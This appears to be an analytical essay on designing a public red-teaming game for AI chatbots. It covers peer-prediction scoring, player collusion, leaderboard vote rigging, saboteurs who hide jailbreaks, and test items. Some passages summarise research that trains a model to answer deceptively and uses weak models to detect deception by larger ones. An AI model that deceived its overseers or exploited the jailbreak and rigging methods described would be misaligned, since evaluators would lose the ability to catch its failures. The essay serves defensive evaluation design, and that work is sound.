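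However, the Bayesian truth serum's guarantee requires many people to judge each response. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works with small groups but gives the maximum reward to people who all blindly give the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions is cumbersome and that people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". An organiser might use the serum for a few disputed responses with many judges each, but not for a queue of 10,000.

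Language models make it possible to score explanations too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to free-form answers from AI models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The idea is that an honest, informative answer makes other participants' answers easier to predict.

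The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. In a separate test, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

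In a red-teaming game, each judge could write a sentence about what is wrong with a model's response, and software could score that sentence by how much it improves a prediction of the partner's sentence. The judges wouldn't have to use the same words. The software should have the model's response when it makes its first prediction, before it gets the judge's sentence. Otherwise, judges could earn points just by copying from the response.

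The evidence for this use is indirect, though. Qiu and colleagues' questions came mostly from exams and had correct answers, and in the retraining experiment only one of the four participating models was told to deceive. Their theorems also do not cover participants who collude, and judges who all wrote the same stock complaint would make one another's sentences very easy to predict.

### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

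Few experiments have tested these rules on people. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known and was the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Mechanical Turk workers played repeatedly and in real time, much as they would in a public game, and settled on false reports that paid more than the truth. The experiment doesn't show what people would do under a rule that makes blind agreement worthless.

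Other results are more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues cite a study by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. They note that participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one without communicating. A list of eight rules might help a red-teaming game in the same way, but "no failure" would still stand out as an obvious answer to settle on. Shnayder and colleagues also cite a simulation in which players gradually moved towards whatever paid best. Honesty was much more stable under payment rules that made it the best-paid strategy.

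In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) tried peer prediction on an online polling platform and found that it could perform about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. This suggests that a public site can run peer prediction. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for red-teaming, where players judge thousands of separate responses and can learn from each score which answers score well.

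### A rule the players could understand

Players would find Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule confusing. At a base rate of 5%, honest judges would lose a point for matching verdicts on unrelated responses in about three quarters of their comparisons, usually because both responses were acceptable. Adding a point to every score, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, would avoid negative totals but would not make the rule clearer.

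A simpler rule would be: "Agree that a response is a failure and you each get 3 points. Agree that it isn't and you each get 1." With these points, a judge should flag a response whenever there is more than a one in four chance that the partner will flag it. If 20% of the queue are failures, a judge with an honest partner can expect the following:

| Judge's strategy | Average points per response |
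|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 1.06 |
| Always answer "no failure" | 0.76 |
| Always answer "failure" | 0.72 |

Reaching 20% would take 1,875 planted failures in the running example, so players would spend about 16% of their time on them. Two judges who always answered "no failure" would earn 1 point per response, slightly less than two honest judges. Two who always answered "failure" would earn 3 points per response, so the organiser would still need test items to catch them.

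The organiser could also use Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction in the background to check whether a player's verdicts depend on the responses. Players need only know that the check exists. If 20% of responses are failures and the comparison uses overall flagging rates, it would typically take about 27 responses to distinguish an honest player from one who always gives the same answer.

The 3-to-1 rule would not keep verdicts on borderline responses steady. In Frongillo and colleagues' model, it creates a tipping point at about the worst 12% of responses. Judges who flag fewer than that drift towards flagging nothing, and those who flag more drift towards flagging everything. To keep the threshold stable, the organiser would have to publish examples from both sides of it and keep correcting judges who moved away from it.

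## Preventing collusion between players

Judges can drift towards "no failure" without any contact, whereas colluders agree on answers that have nothing to do with the response. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected random pairing to keep collusion rare, but players of Google's version of their game found a way to coordinate through the game itself.

A red-teaming game would be harder to protect from collusion than an image-labelling game, mainly because a dishonest verdict looks the same as an honest one. The organiser's best defences are probably a large pool of judges, a new partner for each judge on every response, and a staff check before any author gets paid.

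### How strangers agreed on "carcinoma"

Google launched Image Labeler in late August 2006. Pairs of players had 90 seconds to agree on labels for as many images as they could, and afterwards they could see what their partner had typed. Within a month, players were complaining about partners who labelled all kinds of pictures "carcinoma", "accretion" or "bequeathing". Much of what is known comes from players' comments on *Google Image Labeler Game* (Cutts, 2006), a blog post by a Google engineer.

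One commenter noticed that the odd words were always a partner's first guesses and often arrived as soon as the image appeared, too fast for anyone to have typed them. Another player copied seven of the words from earlier comments, pasted them all into the next game, and matched on "bequeathing" with a partner whose full list was "bequeathing", "yellow" and "stamp". A third player had seen "diphosphonate" among an image's banned words, which suggests that earlier pairs had matched on it and Google had accepted it as a label.

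Players lost nothing by using the trick, because they could add the odd words to their honest guesses. It worked because the words were rare. Two honest players would never match on "diphosphonate", but strangers could pass the word along through the results screen, since anyone who saw a partner use it could try it on the next partner.

Nobody in the comments knew who had started the attack. Some blamed spammers promoting words that advertisers pay a lot for. Others suspected that Google was using robot partners or replacing misspelled words with random ones. One commenter called it a "rendezvous strategy", which best fits the match on "bequeathing". According to the usual account, which also seems to rest largely on what players noticed, Google had filtered out the words by early February 2007, and images that had become cues for them came with an immediate request to pass.

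As one commenter pointed out, Google could safely delete the words that colluding players agreed to type, because honest players would almost never type them. The organiser of a red-teaming game can't delete "failure" or "no failure", because honest players need those answers too.

### What random pairing can stop

If a share *c* of judges collude, random pairing puts two colluders together in *c*² of pairs. When 10% of judges collude, 1% of pairs consist of two colluders, and the chance that three given pairs all do is one in a million. When 50% collude, those figures rise to 25% and 1.6%.

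However, *c*² understates the damage, because a colluder can also match with an honest judge who makes a mistake. Suppose colluders flag every response in the running example, where 5% of responses are failures.

| Judges who collude | Pairs of two colluders | Acceptable responses that a pair wrongly confirms as failures | Chance that a match on "failure" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 77% |
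| 10% | 1% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 25% | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 12% |

When 10% of judges collude, half of the false matches come from pairs with only one colluder.

The scoring rule determines how many judges must collude before they earn more than honest judges. If 20% of the items in the queue are failures and every match earns the same number of points, flagging everything earns more than honest judging only once about 42% of judges do it. The threshold falls to about 13% under the 3-to-1 rule, which awards more points for matching on "failure". The extra points that encourage honest judges to report failures therefore also allow a smaller group to gain from colluding.

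Random pairing is also less effective when few people are playing. The ESP Game's 30-second wait keeps friends apart only if enough strangers are waiting too. If 20 players are online and four of them are friends, each friend has a 3 in 19 (16%) chance of being paired with another in any game. In an hour of two-and-a-half-minute games, that would happen to each friend about four times. With 2,000 players online, it would happen about once every 28 hours of play, on average.

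A red-teaming game can pair people who are online at different times, because the server has stored the model's response. It could collect players' verdicts for a day and then pair them at random, so colluders would gain nothing by all logging in at a quiet hour. But players would have to wait for their scores.

### Where the other ESP safeguards fail

Requiring paired players to have different IP addresses doesn't stop someone who has two internet connections, and it can keep apart honest strangers at the same university. Several people may also share one account. *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2012) reports that some paid workers gave contradictory personal details in different submissions from the same account. The researchers suspected that whole offices were sharing accounts, but had only anecdotal evidence.

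Pairing players with pre-recorded partners, which replay guesses from earlier games, would stop players from earning points by all typing "a". But a judge who always answers "no failure" would match stored honest verdicts more often than an honest judge would. Pre-recorded partners also can't be used for new responses, which have no stored verdicts. Players may learn to spot these partners, too. Regulars at Image Labeler reportedly recognised theirs by a familiar set of images that always came with the same labels in the same order.

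Pre-recorded partners also complicate the threshold. Three separate live pairs provide six opinions, but three players who each match the same stored verdict provide only four, so the organiser should count each stored verdict once.

Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed an alarm that treats fast agreement as a sign of collusion. Yu and Yan, in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, point out that it fails when there are only two possible answers, because honest players who are good at the game are fast too. Colluders can also avoid the alarm by waiting before they answer. Robertson and colleagues slowed down their program, which played without seeing the images, to make it look human. It entered a label every 4.4 seconds, compared with every 5.1 seconds for people.

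Making each used answer taboo for the rest of the session stops players from relying on a single word such as "a". But the Image Labeler attackers used about nine words, and players who boasted about their scores in the comments on Cutts's post had mostly matched on 8 to 12 images in a game, so a list of nine words could have lasted nearly the whole session. Players also reportedly typed "x" when an image failed to load, and switched to "blank" or "none" when the game wouldn't accept "x" twice in a row. In a game with only two possible verdicts, the rule would end play after two responses.

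**Thresholds.** Requiring more than one pair of players to agree on a label works better against a code that depends on the order of the images than against a fixed list of words that colluders try on every image. When players choose between only two verdicts, even an order-based code often meets the threshold. If the code produces "failure" half the time, three pairs of colluders will all call a given response a failure one time in eight.

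Requiring judges to name the rule that a response breaks would make collusion slightly harder, because the colluders' code would then have to specify one of eight rules. But they could still agree to always choose the first rule on the list.

### Signals between two strangers

Two players can also set up a code during a game without having met. Yu and Yan noticed this while designing *Cat or Dog*, in which two teams of two race to identify an animal. In an early design, partners whose answers differed could try again when a light came on. Because there were only two possible answers, a player who saw the light knew that the partner had given the opposite answer. One player could repeatedly answer "cat", whatever the picture showed, to tell a willing partner to do the same.

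The final design allows one answer per round and has no light. If one team's answers differ before the other team has agreed, the other team gets the coins. As a result, a player who loses a round can't easily tell what their partner answered, and a team that tries to set up a code loses points.

In a pilot study, players labelled 1,613 images, and 98.3% of the labels were correct. This shows that a two-answer game can work, although telling a cat from a dog is much easier than judging a model's response. It doesn't show that the defences against collusion work, because the players were volunteers from a university department and a local software company who had little reason to cheat.

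Some of Yu and Yan's design would suit red-teaming. Judges should get only one answer per response, and the organiser can also give them a new partner each time so that nobody can respond to a signal. Showing scores only after every 20 responses would help hide what each partner answered. But a race would encourage judges to skim, and a penalty for disagreement would discourage them from flagging subtle failures. Under the 3-to-1 rule, flagging is worthwhile if the chance that the partner also flags is above one in four. Taking away a point for each mismatch would raise that threshold to one in three.

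*KissKissBan* instead relies on a third player, the blocker. Ho and colleagues argue that the blocker will try to detect and break up any coalition between the other two. A blocker can notice an odd word, but would learn much less from seeing two judges answer "failure".

### Vote-rigging on model leaderboards

The closest evidence on organised cheating in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site rates each model using all the votes. Rigging a vote is easier than faking a match in an output-agreement game because it doesn't require a partner, but each rigged vote is only one among many thousands.

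In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack. The attacker works out which model wrote a response, which simple software could do with more than 95% accuracy, and then votes for the model they want to promote. It took 3,127 rigged votes to move the fifth-placed model to first, but only 381 to move a model near the bottom up four places.

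These figures count only the votes. The simulated attacker abstained whenever the chosen model didn't appear, so reaching first place took about 206,000 prompts. Later methods are more efficient. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a vote between any two models slightly changes the ratings of the others. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 rigged votes moved a model up by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only when that model appeared. In *InterPol* (2026), lifting a model from fifth to first place took 45,800 interactions, but only 22,200 when the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

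All these attacks were simulated. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings, though a careful one might have gone unnoticed. The site already had some protection against bots and limited each user's activity, and it was adding logins.

Huang and colleagues estimated that without defences an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises a model. They express the total cost as

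(*N* / *m*, rounded up) × cost of an account + *N* × cost of an action + cost of preparation,

where *N* is the number of actions the attacker needs and *m* is the number allowed per account. If each account could enter 1,000 prompts, an attack that took 206,000 would need 206 accounts. At 100 prompts each, it would need 2,060. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit with reference to normal use, for example at the median, but that would restrict half of all honest users.

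A red-teaming game could impose the same costs. If it had 1,000 honest judges, someone would need about 111 fake accounts to control 10% of the pool and 1,000 to control half. Requiring a phone number for each account would make this more expensive, but it could also put off honest players. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they lose their anonymity, and some red-teamers may not want their names attached to the prompts they write.

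Raising the prizes could attract more cheaters. Eickhoff and de Vries cite a study of image annotation in which higher pay improved the work up to a point. Beyond that, the work got worse because more cheaters joined.

### Spotting suspicious votes

Leaderboard researchers have also tried to identify cheats by how they vote. Min and colleagues simulated suspending anyone who cast the same vote 100 times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. An attacker could avoid suspension by voting at random when the promoted model wasn't present. Attackers who voted at random could be detected by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users, but attackers who followed the public ranking could not. Attackers using another method mostly avoided detection by mixing in some normal votes, which reduced their gain by less than 15%.

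Huang and colleagues found that adding random errors to the ranking before publishing it let them catch people who copied it. But larger errors also made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

Min and colleagues then tried discarding votes that were unlikely given past results. Even with their strictest filter, two of the attacks moved a model up six or seven places. In a red-teaming game, such a filter could do more harm than good, because it would also discard the verdicts of judges who had noticed a failure that most people miss.

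Random pairing makes it hard to detect collusion by looking for pairs of accounts that agree suspiciously often. If 1,000 judges each assess 600 responses, any two of them will be partners less than once on average. The organiser would learn more by giving suspected accounts the same set of responses and comparing their mistakes. This check should include accounts that flag at a normal rate because, as Eickhoff and de Vries warn, clever cheaters can learn how often each answer usually occurs and choose at random in the same proportions.

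An alternative is to say how much cheating a result could withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, do this for claims that one model beats another. Their method works like a series of bets:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on model A in every vote. In one version, the money grows by half when A wins and shrinks by half when B wins.
2. If A has no real advantage and all the votes are honest, there is at most a 5% chance that the gambler will ever reach $20.
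3. A forged vote can multiply the money by 1.5 at most. If the gambler has $1,000, which is 50 times the $20 needed, the claim can withstand nine forged votes, because 1.5 multiplied by itself nine times is about 38 and ten times is about 58.

Changing an existing vote does more damage than adding one, because turning a loss into a win triples the money. The same $1,000 therefore protects against only three changed votes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the results and casts all the forged votes at once.

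In tests on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, a few hundred rigged votes made standard confidence intervals support false rankings, but Khosravi and Huo's method stayed valid. The rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 rigged votes. When it compared all pairs of models at once, the method could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

This approach needs more votes than a red-teaming game would normally collect for one response. With the bets above, supporting the claim that honest judges tend to flag a response would take eight unanimous verdicts if none were forged, and nine if one might be. Three matching pairs provide only six verdicts. The method is better suited to broader claims, such as the claim that one model breaks a privacy rule more often than another.

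### Authors who bring their own judges

An author who earns money for confirmed failures has an obvious reason to recruit judges. Hiding the author's name won't stop this, because the author can tell a friendly judge what the prompt says. That judge has an easier task than leaderboard attackers, who can recognise a model they didn't build from its response to a prompt they chose. The organiser can't hide the prompt either, because judges have to see it to detect staged failures.

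Suppose an author recruits 10% of the judges and submits 200 acceptable responses. The recruited judges flag these responses and judge everything else honestly, so their overall records look normal. Pairs of judges will confirm about 7 of the 200, earning the author roughly $360 at $50 each. An author who recruited no judges would still earn about $100, because honest pairs wrongly confirm 1% of acceptable responses.

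A $2 deposit for each submission, refunded if judges confirm the failure, would make both schemes unprofitable. Submitting real failures would still be profitable, since pairs of judges confirm 64% of them. However, a deposit could exclude people with little money. Requiring three pairs to match would block almost all the false claims, but it would also cut the share of real failures confirmed from 64% to 26%.

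It would be better for staff to check every confirmed failure before paying for it. Without collusion, pairs in the running example confirm 415 of 10,000 responses, so staff would read about 4% of the queue. But these checks wouldn't reveal real failures that colluding judges had dismissed.

Friendly judges could also improve their odds by skipping everything except the author's submissions. Chatbot Arena's simulated attackers similarly abstained from most votes. The organiser should therefore limit how many responses a judge can see, not just how many verdicts they can give.

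Players could also build a false reputation. Eickhoff and de Vries describe workers on crowdsourcing sites who posted small tasks, completed them themselves and approved their own work. This raised their approval rate and cost them only the site's fee. In a red-teaming game, someone could submit blatant failures and use a second account to judge them correctly. A judge's reputation should therefore depend on test items the organiser has chosen, not on matches over other players' submissions.

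### Judges who ask the same chatbot

Judges who copy the same chatbot's verdict can spoil the results much as colluders do, even though they haven't agreed to cheat and each may think that asking for help is harmless.

No one seems to have directly measured collusion in an output-agreement game. But two copies of Robertson and colleagues' program would presumably type the same words in the same order, and so match on every image without seeing any of them.

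Suppose half the judges in the running example copy a chatbot that is as accurate as a judge working alone. Both partners will be copying it in a quarter of pairs. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to those judges make on their own, a match on "failure" will be correct 52% of the time instead of 77%. If every judge copies it, such a match will be correct 30% of the time, and raising the threshold won't help because every pair will repeat the chatbot's answer.

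More accurate chatbots would make fewer mistakes, but players would then add little to what the organiser could learn by asking the chatbot directly. The game is worth running only if people notice things that chatbots miss.

Ordinary test items may not catch judges who copy a chatbot's answers, because a good chatbot will get most items right. Honest judges will often agree with it too, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than agreement alone. The organiser could run popular chatbots on the test items and keep, for each chatbot, the ones it gets wrong. On 20 such items, an honest judge who errs 10% to 20% of the time would give the chatbot's wrong answer about two to four times, while someone who always copied it would do so nearly every time. The organiser would have to update these items whenever the chatbots changed, and should include only mistakes that people can recognise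 without help.

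## Handling trolls and deliberate failure

Colluders cheat for points, so the organiser can discourage them by making cheating pay less. Some players don't care about points. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a rule against giving out customers' addresses, and four such people join the game:

- A troll flags every response, or reverses every verdict, because spoiling the results is funny.
- A saboteur knows a jailbreak that gets addresses out of the chatbot and wants to keep using it. Whenever a response to that jailbreak comes up, the saboteur passes or answers "no failure".
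- A partisan prefers a rival company's chatbot. The partisan flags this chatbot's responses regardless of their content and clears the rival's.
- An author tells the chatbot an invented customer's address, asks for it back and submits the reply as a leak. This is a staged failure.

Someone who stages a failure may want prize money. No change to the judges' scoring would help, because the judges who confirm a staged failure can be honest.

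### Why red-teaming attracts them

Players in a red-teaming game have to be hostile to a model and fair to a stranger at the same time. Someone who enjoys tricking a chatbot may also enjoy tricking the game, and someone who dislikes AI companies gets a chance to embarrass one. Players who label photographs of dogs don't have these temptations.

Most red-teamers may still be well-meaning, and Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious. But for their interviews they first approached the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaks, and a person who wants to keep a jailbreak secret is unlikely to be among them.

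Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied messages that the public sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. Rudeness is a reasonable sign of a troll in ordinary conversation, but in red-teaming an abusive prompt may be what the organiser asked for, so a person's prompts are weak evidence of whether they will judge honestly.

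Eickhoff and de Vries considered truly malicious workers "rather theoretical" on large crowdsourcing platforms. They expected malicious workers to be more common in small projects, where each one does more harm. A game about a single company's model could easily be a small project.

One determined person can also do lasting damage to a crowdsourced project. In 2011, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 for reassembling shredded documents. A team from the University of California, San Diego, let anyone move the pieces on a shared online board. According to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), overnight attacks wiped out the team's progress and knocked it out of the lead. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* attributes the attacks to a single software engineer. The team could restore the lost work from backups, but activity on the site fell to about a tenth of its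 earlier level and did not recover. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a review of such contests, concludes that sabotage has "asymmetric power".

### What one judge can block

A player in an output-agreement game can prevent a match in their own pair but can't undo another pair's match. The table shows what happens when different judges are paired with an honest partner in the running example, where 5% of responses are failures.

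| Judge | Matches an honest partner | Pair confirms a real failure | Pair wrongly confirms an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 81% | 64% | 1% |
| Always answers "failure" | 13.5% | 80% | 10% |
| Reverses every verdict | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Always answers "no failure" | 86.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Lies only about one jailbreak | about 81% | 0% for that jailbreak | 1% |

The match rule works well against a lone troll who flags everything. When the troll flags an acceptable response, the honest partner usually doesn't, so their answers don't match and the false "failure" doesn't count.

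The same rule lets any one judge block confirmation of a real failure. Suppose 10% of judges are saboteurs who always answer "no failure". Then 19% of pairs contain at least one saboteur and cannot confirm a failure. Of the 500 failures in a queue of 10,000, pairs will confirm 259 instead of 320, split on 202, and agree to dismiss 39.

How the organiser handles the 202 failures matters most. If the organiser discards unmatched responses, the saboteurs succeed. If staff review them, the saboteurs only cause a delay, but staff must find the 202 failures among nearly 1,760 split verdicts.

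The organiser can reduce that work by showing each split response to one new pair of judges. These pairs will confirm another 105 failures, bringing the total to 364, or 73%. That is more than the 64% that honest judges confirm in a single round without saboteurs. Staff then need to read only the roughly 340 responses that split twice. The second round adds about 18% to the number of verdicts the game needs.

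The organiser should stop after one extra round, so that chance doesn't decide borderline cases. The server must also keep the original judges out of the second round, or a saboteur could block the same response twice.

### Passing without a veto

A pass button like the ESP Game's would give saboteurs another way to keep failures from being recorded. Both players had to press it to skip an image, so a player who refused to pass or type anything sensible could hold up a partner until time ran out. Von Ahn and Dabbish also retired images that pairs kept passing on. Under a similar rule in a red-teaming game, a few saboteurs could get a failure retired by repeatedly passing on it.

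When a judge passes on a response, it should stay in the queue and go to another judge. If three different judges pass, staff should review the response, since the judges may be honest players who found it confusing or upsetting.

Limiting passes fairly is harder, because players need to be able to refuse disturbing material. The organiser could let players exclude whole categories, such as sexual content or self-harm, before they start, and limit passes on everything else. Saboteurs couldn't block privacy failures by excluding that category, because they would no longer be shown any. If they kept the category and passed on every leaked address, they would soon run out of passes.

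### Scoring players across partners

If judges get a new partner for every response, one troll does little harm to any honest judge's score. Even if 10% of judges reverse every verdict, an honest judge's match rate falls only from 81% to 75%. The organiser should still avoid assessing anyone on just a few rounds, because an honest judge can meet several trolls in a row.

Over many partners, the troll stands out. Someone who matches only 19% of 50 different partners is almost certainly the cause of the disagreements.

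However, the match rate doesn't help detect saboteurs. A judge who always answers "no failure" would have one of the highest match rates in the game, and one who lies about a single jailbreak would have almost the same match rate as everyone else.

The organiser can learn more from how each judge rated responses that staff later confirmed were failures. An honest judge who flags 80% of failures has only a 1 in 3,125 chance of clearing five out of five. The organiser should compare judges who saw the same or similar failures, because some failures are so subtle that most honest judges miss them.

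### Test items

Retrospective checks take time and work only after someone has found the failure. Test items, whose correct answers the organiser already knows, can reveal a bad judge sooner. Yu and Yan call these items traps and suggest that they could be the ultimate way to prevent cheating, but note that they reduce the amount of new data a game produces. Yu and Yan did not use any traps in their pilot study.

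Suppose the organiser gives each judge 20 test items and requires *m* correct answers. A judge who is right with probability *p* on each item passes with probability

Σ C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right.

| Correct answers required | Judge who is right 80% of the time passes | Guesser passes |
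|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 99% | 25% |
| 14 of 20 | 91% | 6% |
| 16 of 20 | 63% | 0.6% |

A pass mark of 14 is a sensible compromise, but a guesser's 6% chance of passing matters if they can open new accounts, because they would pass after about 17 attempts on average. With 40 items and a pass mark of 28, 96% of judges who are 80% accurate would pass, and fewer than 1% of guessers would.

These figures assume that a guesser has a 50% chance of being right on each item. If the test items resemble the queue, only one of the 20 is a failure, and a judge who always answers "no failure" scores 19. That judge passes any test with 14 or more acceptable responses, so the test needs at least 7 failures. It also needs at least 7 acceptable responses to stop a judge who flags everything.

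The simplest mix is ten acceptable responses and ten failures. A judge who always gives the same answer then scores exactly 10, while the honest judge in the running example passes 98% of the time. But a saboteur who gets every acceptable response right needs to flag only 4 of the 10 failures to reach the pass mark of 14. The organiser can prevent this by also requiring at least 6 correct answers on the failures, which 97% of honest judges would achieve.

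Judges also need to see test items early. If one response in ten is a test item, a judge will see 20 of them only after 200 responses. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100 minutes, longer than the 91 minutes the average ESP Game player spent on the game in total. It would be better to make half of a newcomer's first 40 responses test items and hold back the newcomer's other verdicts until the test items have been scored. Later, the planted failures that raise the base rate can also serve as test items.

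The organiser should choose test items that knowledgeable people agree on, or the test will remove people with honest but unusual opinions. Eickhoff and de Vries recommend including some very easy questions to catch people who aren't reading at all. In their own study, one of every ten web pages in a set wasn't in English, and workers had to say so. But easy items alone would let careless judges through. Players will also share the answers if the same items are reused.

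### Why repetition doesn't stop a selective liar

Von Ahn explained in a 2006 talk at Google how test images and repetition were supposed to protect the ESP Game. The game stored a player's labels only if the player had labelled the test images correctly. It then accepted a label only after *N* pairs of players had agreed on it. If *X* is the probability that a label is wrong even though the players passed their tests, the probability that it is still wrong after *N* repetitions is *X*ᴺ. With *X* at 10%, three repetitions would reduce the probability of a wrong label to 0.1%.

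The calculation multiplies together each pair's chance of being wrong. As von Ahn said, this requires the repetitions to be independent. It also requires *X* to apply to the specific item, and a saboteur can make sure that it doesn't.

A saboteur who wants to keep one jailbreak hidden can answer every test item honestly and misjudge only the responses that jailbreak produced. The tests then give a low value of *X*, which is accurate for most of the queue but badly wrong for those responses. The organiser can't include the jailbreak in a test without already knowing about it.

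Repetition makes sabotage easier, because each additional pair is another chance to block the match. *X*ᴺ applies to wrong answers that enough pairs agree on, but the saboteur succeeds if too few pairs agree on anything. The table shows the chance of confirming a real failure when every required pair must match and there is no second round.

| Pairs that must match on "failure" | No saboteurs | 10% of judges protect this jailbreak |
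|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 52% |
| Two | 41% | 27% |
| Three | 26% | 14% |

A low threshold, combined with a new pair for split responses and a staff check on confirmed failures, would therefore protect the game better than a high threshold. Staff can remove false alarms, but they would never see the real failures that a high threshold filtered out.

Von Ahn said in a talk that the ESP Game's safeguards "fully prevent cheating", and that cheating had not yet spoiled its labels. Google launched its version of the game the following month, and players soon complained that others were entering "carcinoma" for images that had nothing to do with it.

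### Deciding whom to trust

If some people repeatedly give false answers, an organiser can learn more from a person's whole record than from any one answer. Ju and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small language model to recognise unsafe messages. They used about 200 messages, roughly ten from each simulated user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls.

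Their best method worked in three steps:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several groups, and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the others.
2. Discard all the labels from any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
3. Among the remaining users, discard individual labels that disagree with the predictions.

The table gives the trained model's error rate on clean data. Without any trolls, it was 4%.

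| Kind of troll | No filtering | Filtering labels only | Filtering users and labels | Removing every false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Always answers "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Always answers "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Writes disguised unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Removing whole users without also checking individual labels was less effective, with an error rate of 23% for the first kind of troll. Those trolls told the truth a fifth of the time, so removing them also discarded correct labels. The best method found 83% of the first kind of troll's false labels, but 46% of the labels it discarded were not false.

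Ju and colleagues call the last kind "gaslight trolls", and none of their methods worked better against them than doing nothing. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the disguised messages. A saboteur who marks subtle failures as acceptable creates much the same problem, because the organiser has few correct verdicts to compare with the false ones. A current model would probably recognise more of the disguised messages without training, but the most valuable failures to find in red-teaming are those that models don't yet recognise.

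In a further test on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, taking a user's other messages into account also helped to identify bad ones. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the test looked for bad messages rather than false verdicts.

A worker's reputation from other tasks is a poor substitute for this kind of record. Eickhoff and de Vries counted workers as cheaters if they failed an easy question or disagreed with the majority at least half the time. Requiring a 99% approval rate for past work instead of 95% reduced the share of cheaters only from 28.4% to 26.2%. A qualifying round reduced it to 19%, but the work then took 145 hours instead of about 3. Most of these cheaters were probably hurrying, and a patient saboteur would pass a qualifying round more easily than they would.

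A reputation based on agreement with the game's own results is dangerous too. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system that the social network X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Users write notes and other users rate them. The software models each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

where *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the political leanings of the rater and the note. It publishes a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In practice, a note needs support from people who usually disagree. The software also ignores raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two thirds of the time.

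When only a few of the 10,750 simulated raters marked down notes they considered helpful, the software removed most of those raters. When about 12% did so every time, it published no helpful notes. Even without coordinating, the bad raters were now numerous enough to influence the decisions, so their ratings matched the decisions and the software treated them as reliable.

In simulations of Community Notes, raters who marked down only one political side's notes needed to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress that side's helpful notes, or as little as 5% if honest raters were also polarised or chose notes by their politics. At 20%, they suppressed every helpful note from that side without affecting the other side's notes. The simulated raters behaved as the software assumes, and Community Notes is not an output-agreement game. But both systems require different people to approve something,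 so a minority can block it.

A judge's reputation should depend only on test items and responses that staff have checked. The organiser should keep a separate record for each rule, since a saboteur may judge reliably on every rule except the one on privacy. A good record should qualify a judge's verdict to count, but a better record should not give it more weight. Otherwise, a saboteur could judge honestly for weeks to gain more influence over the one response that matters to them.

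Truong and colleagues found that as targeted suppression increased, the share of targeted notes that the software published fell from around 20% to around 1%. The organizers of a red-teaming game could treat a similar drop in confirmed privacy failures as another warning sign. The author chooses a rule before anyone judges the response, so saboteurs can't hide the drop by misclassifying failures. The drop may instead mean that the developer fixed the problem, but in that case judges will still flag old privacy failures that appear as test items.

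When the organiser identifies a troll, banning the account may just lead the troll to open a new one. The server could instead ignore the troll's verdicts and pair the troll with pre-recorded partners, so no honest player wastes a round. The organiser will sometimes suspect honest players, so staff should review these cases before making this treatment permanent.

### Partisans and comparisons between companies

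Von Ahn's talk includes an early example of partisans rigging a vote with no prize at stake. The technology website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best American graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote one of their own. Every other university got fewer than 1,000 votes.

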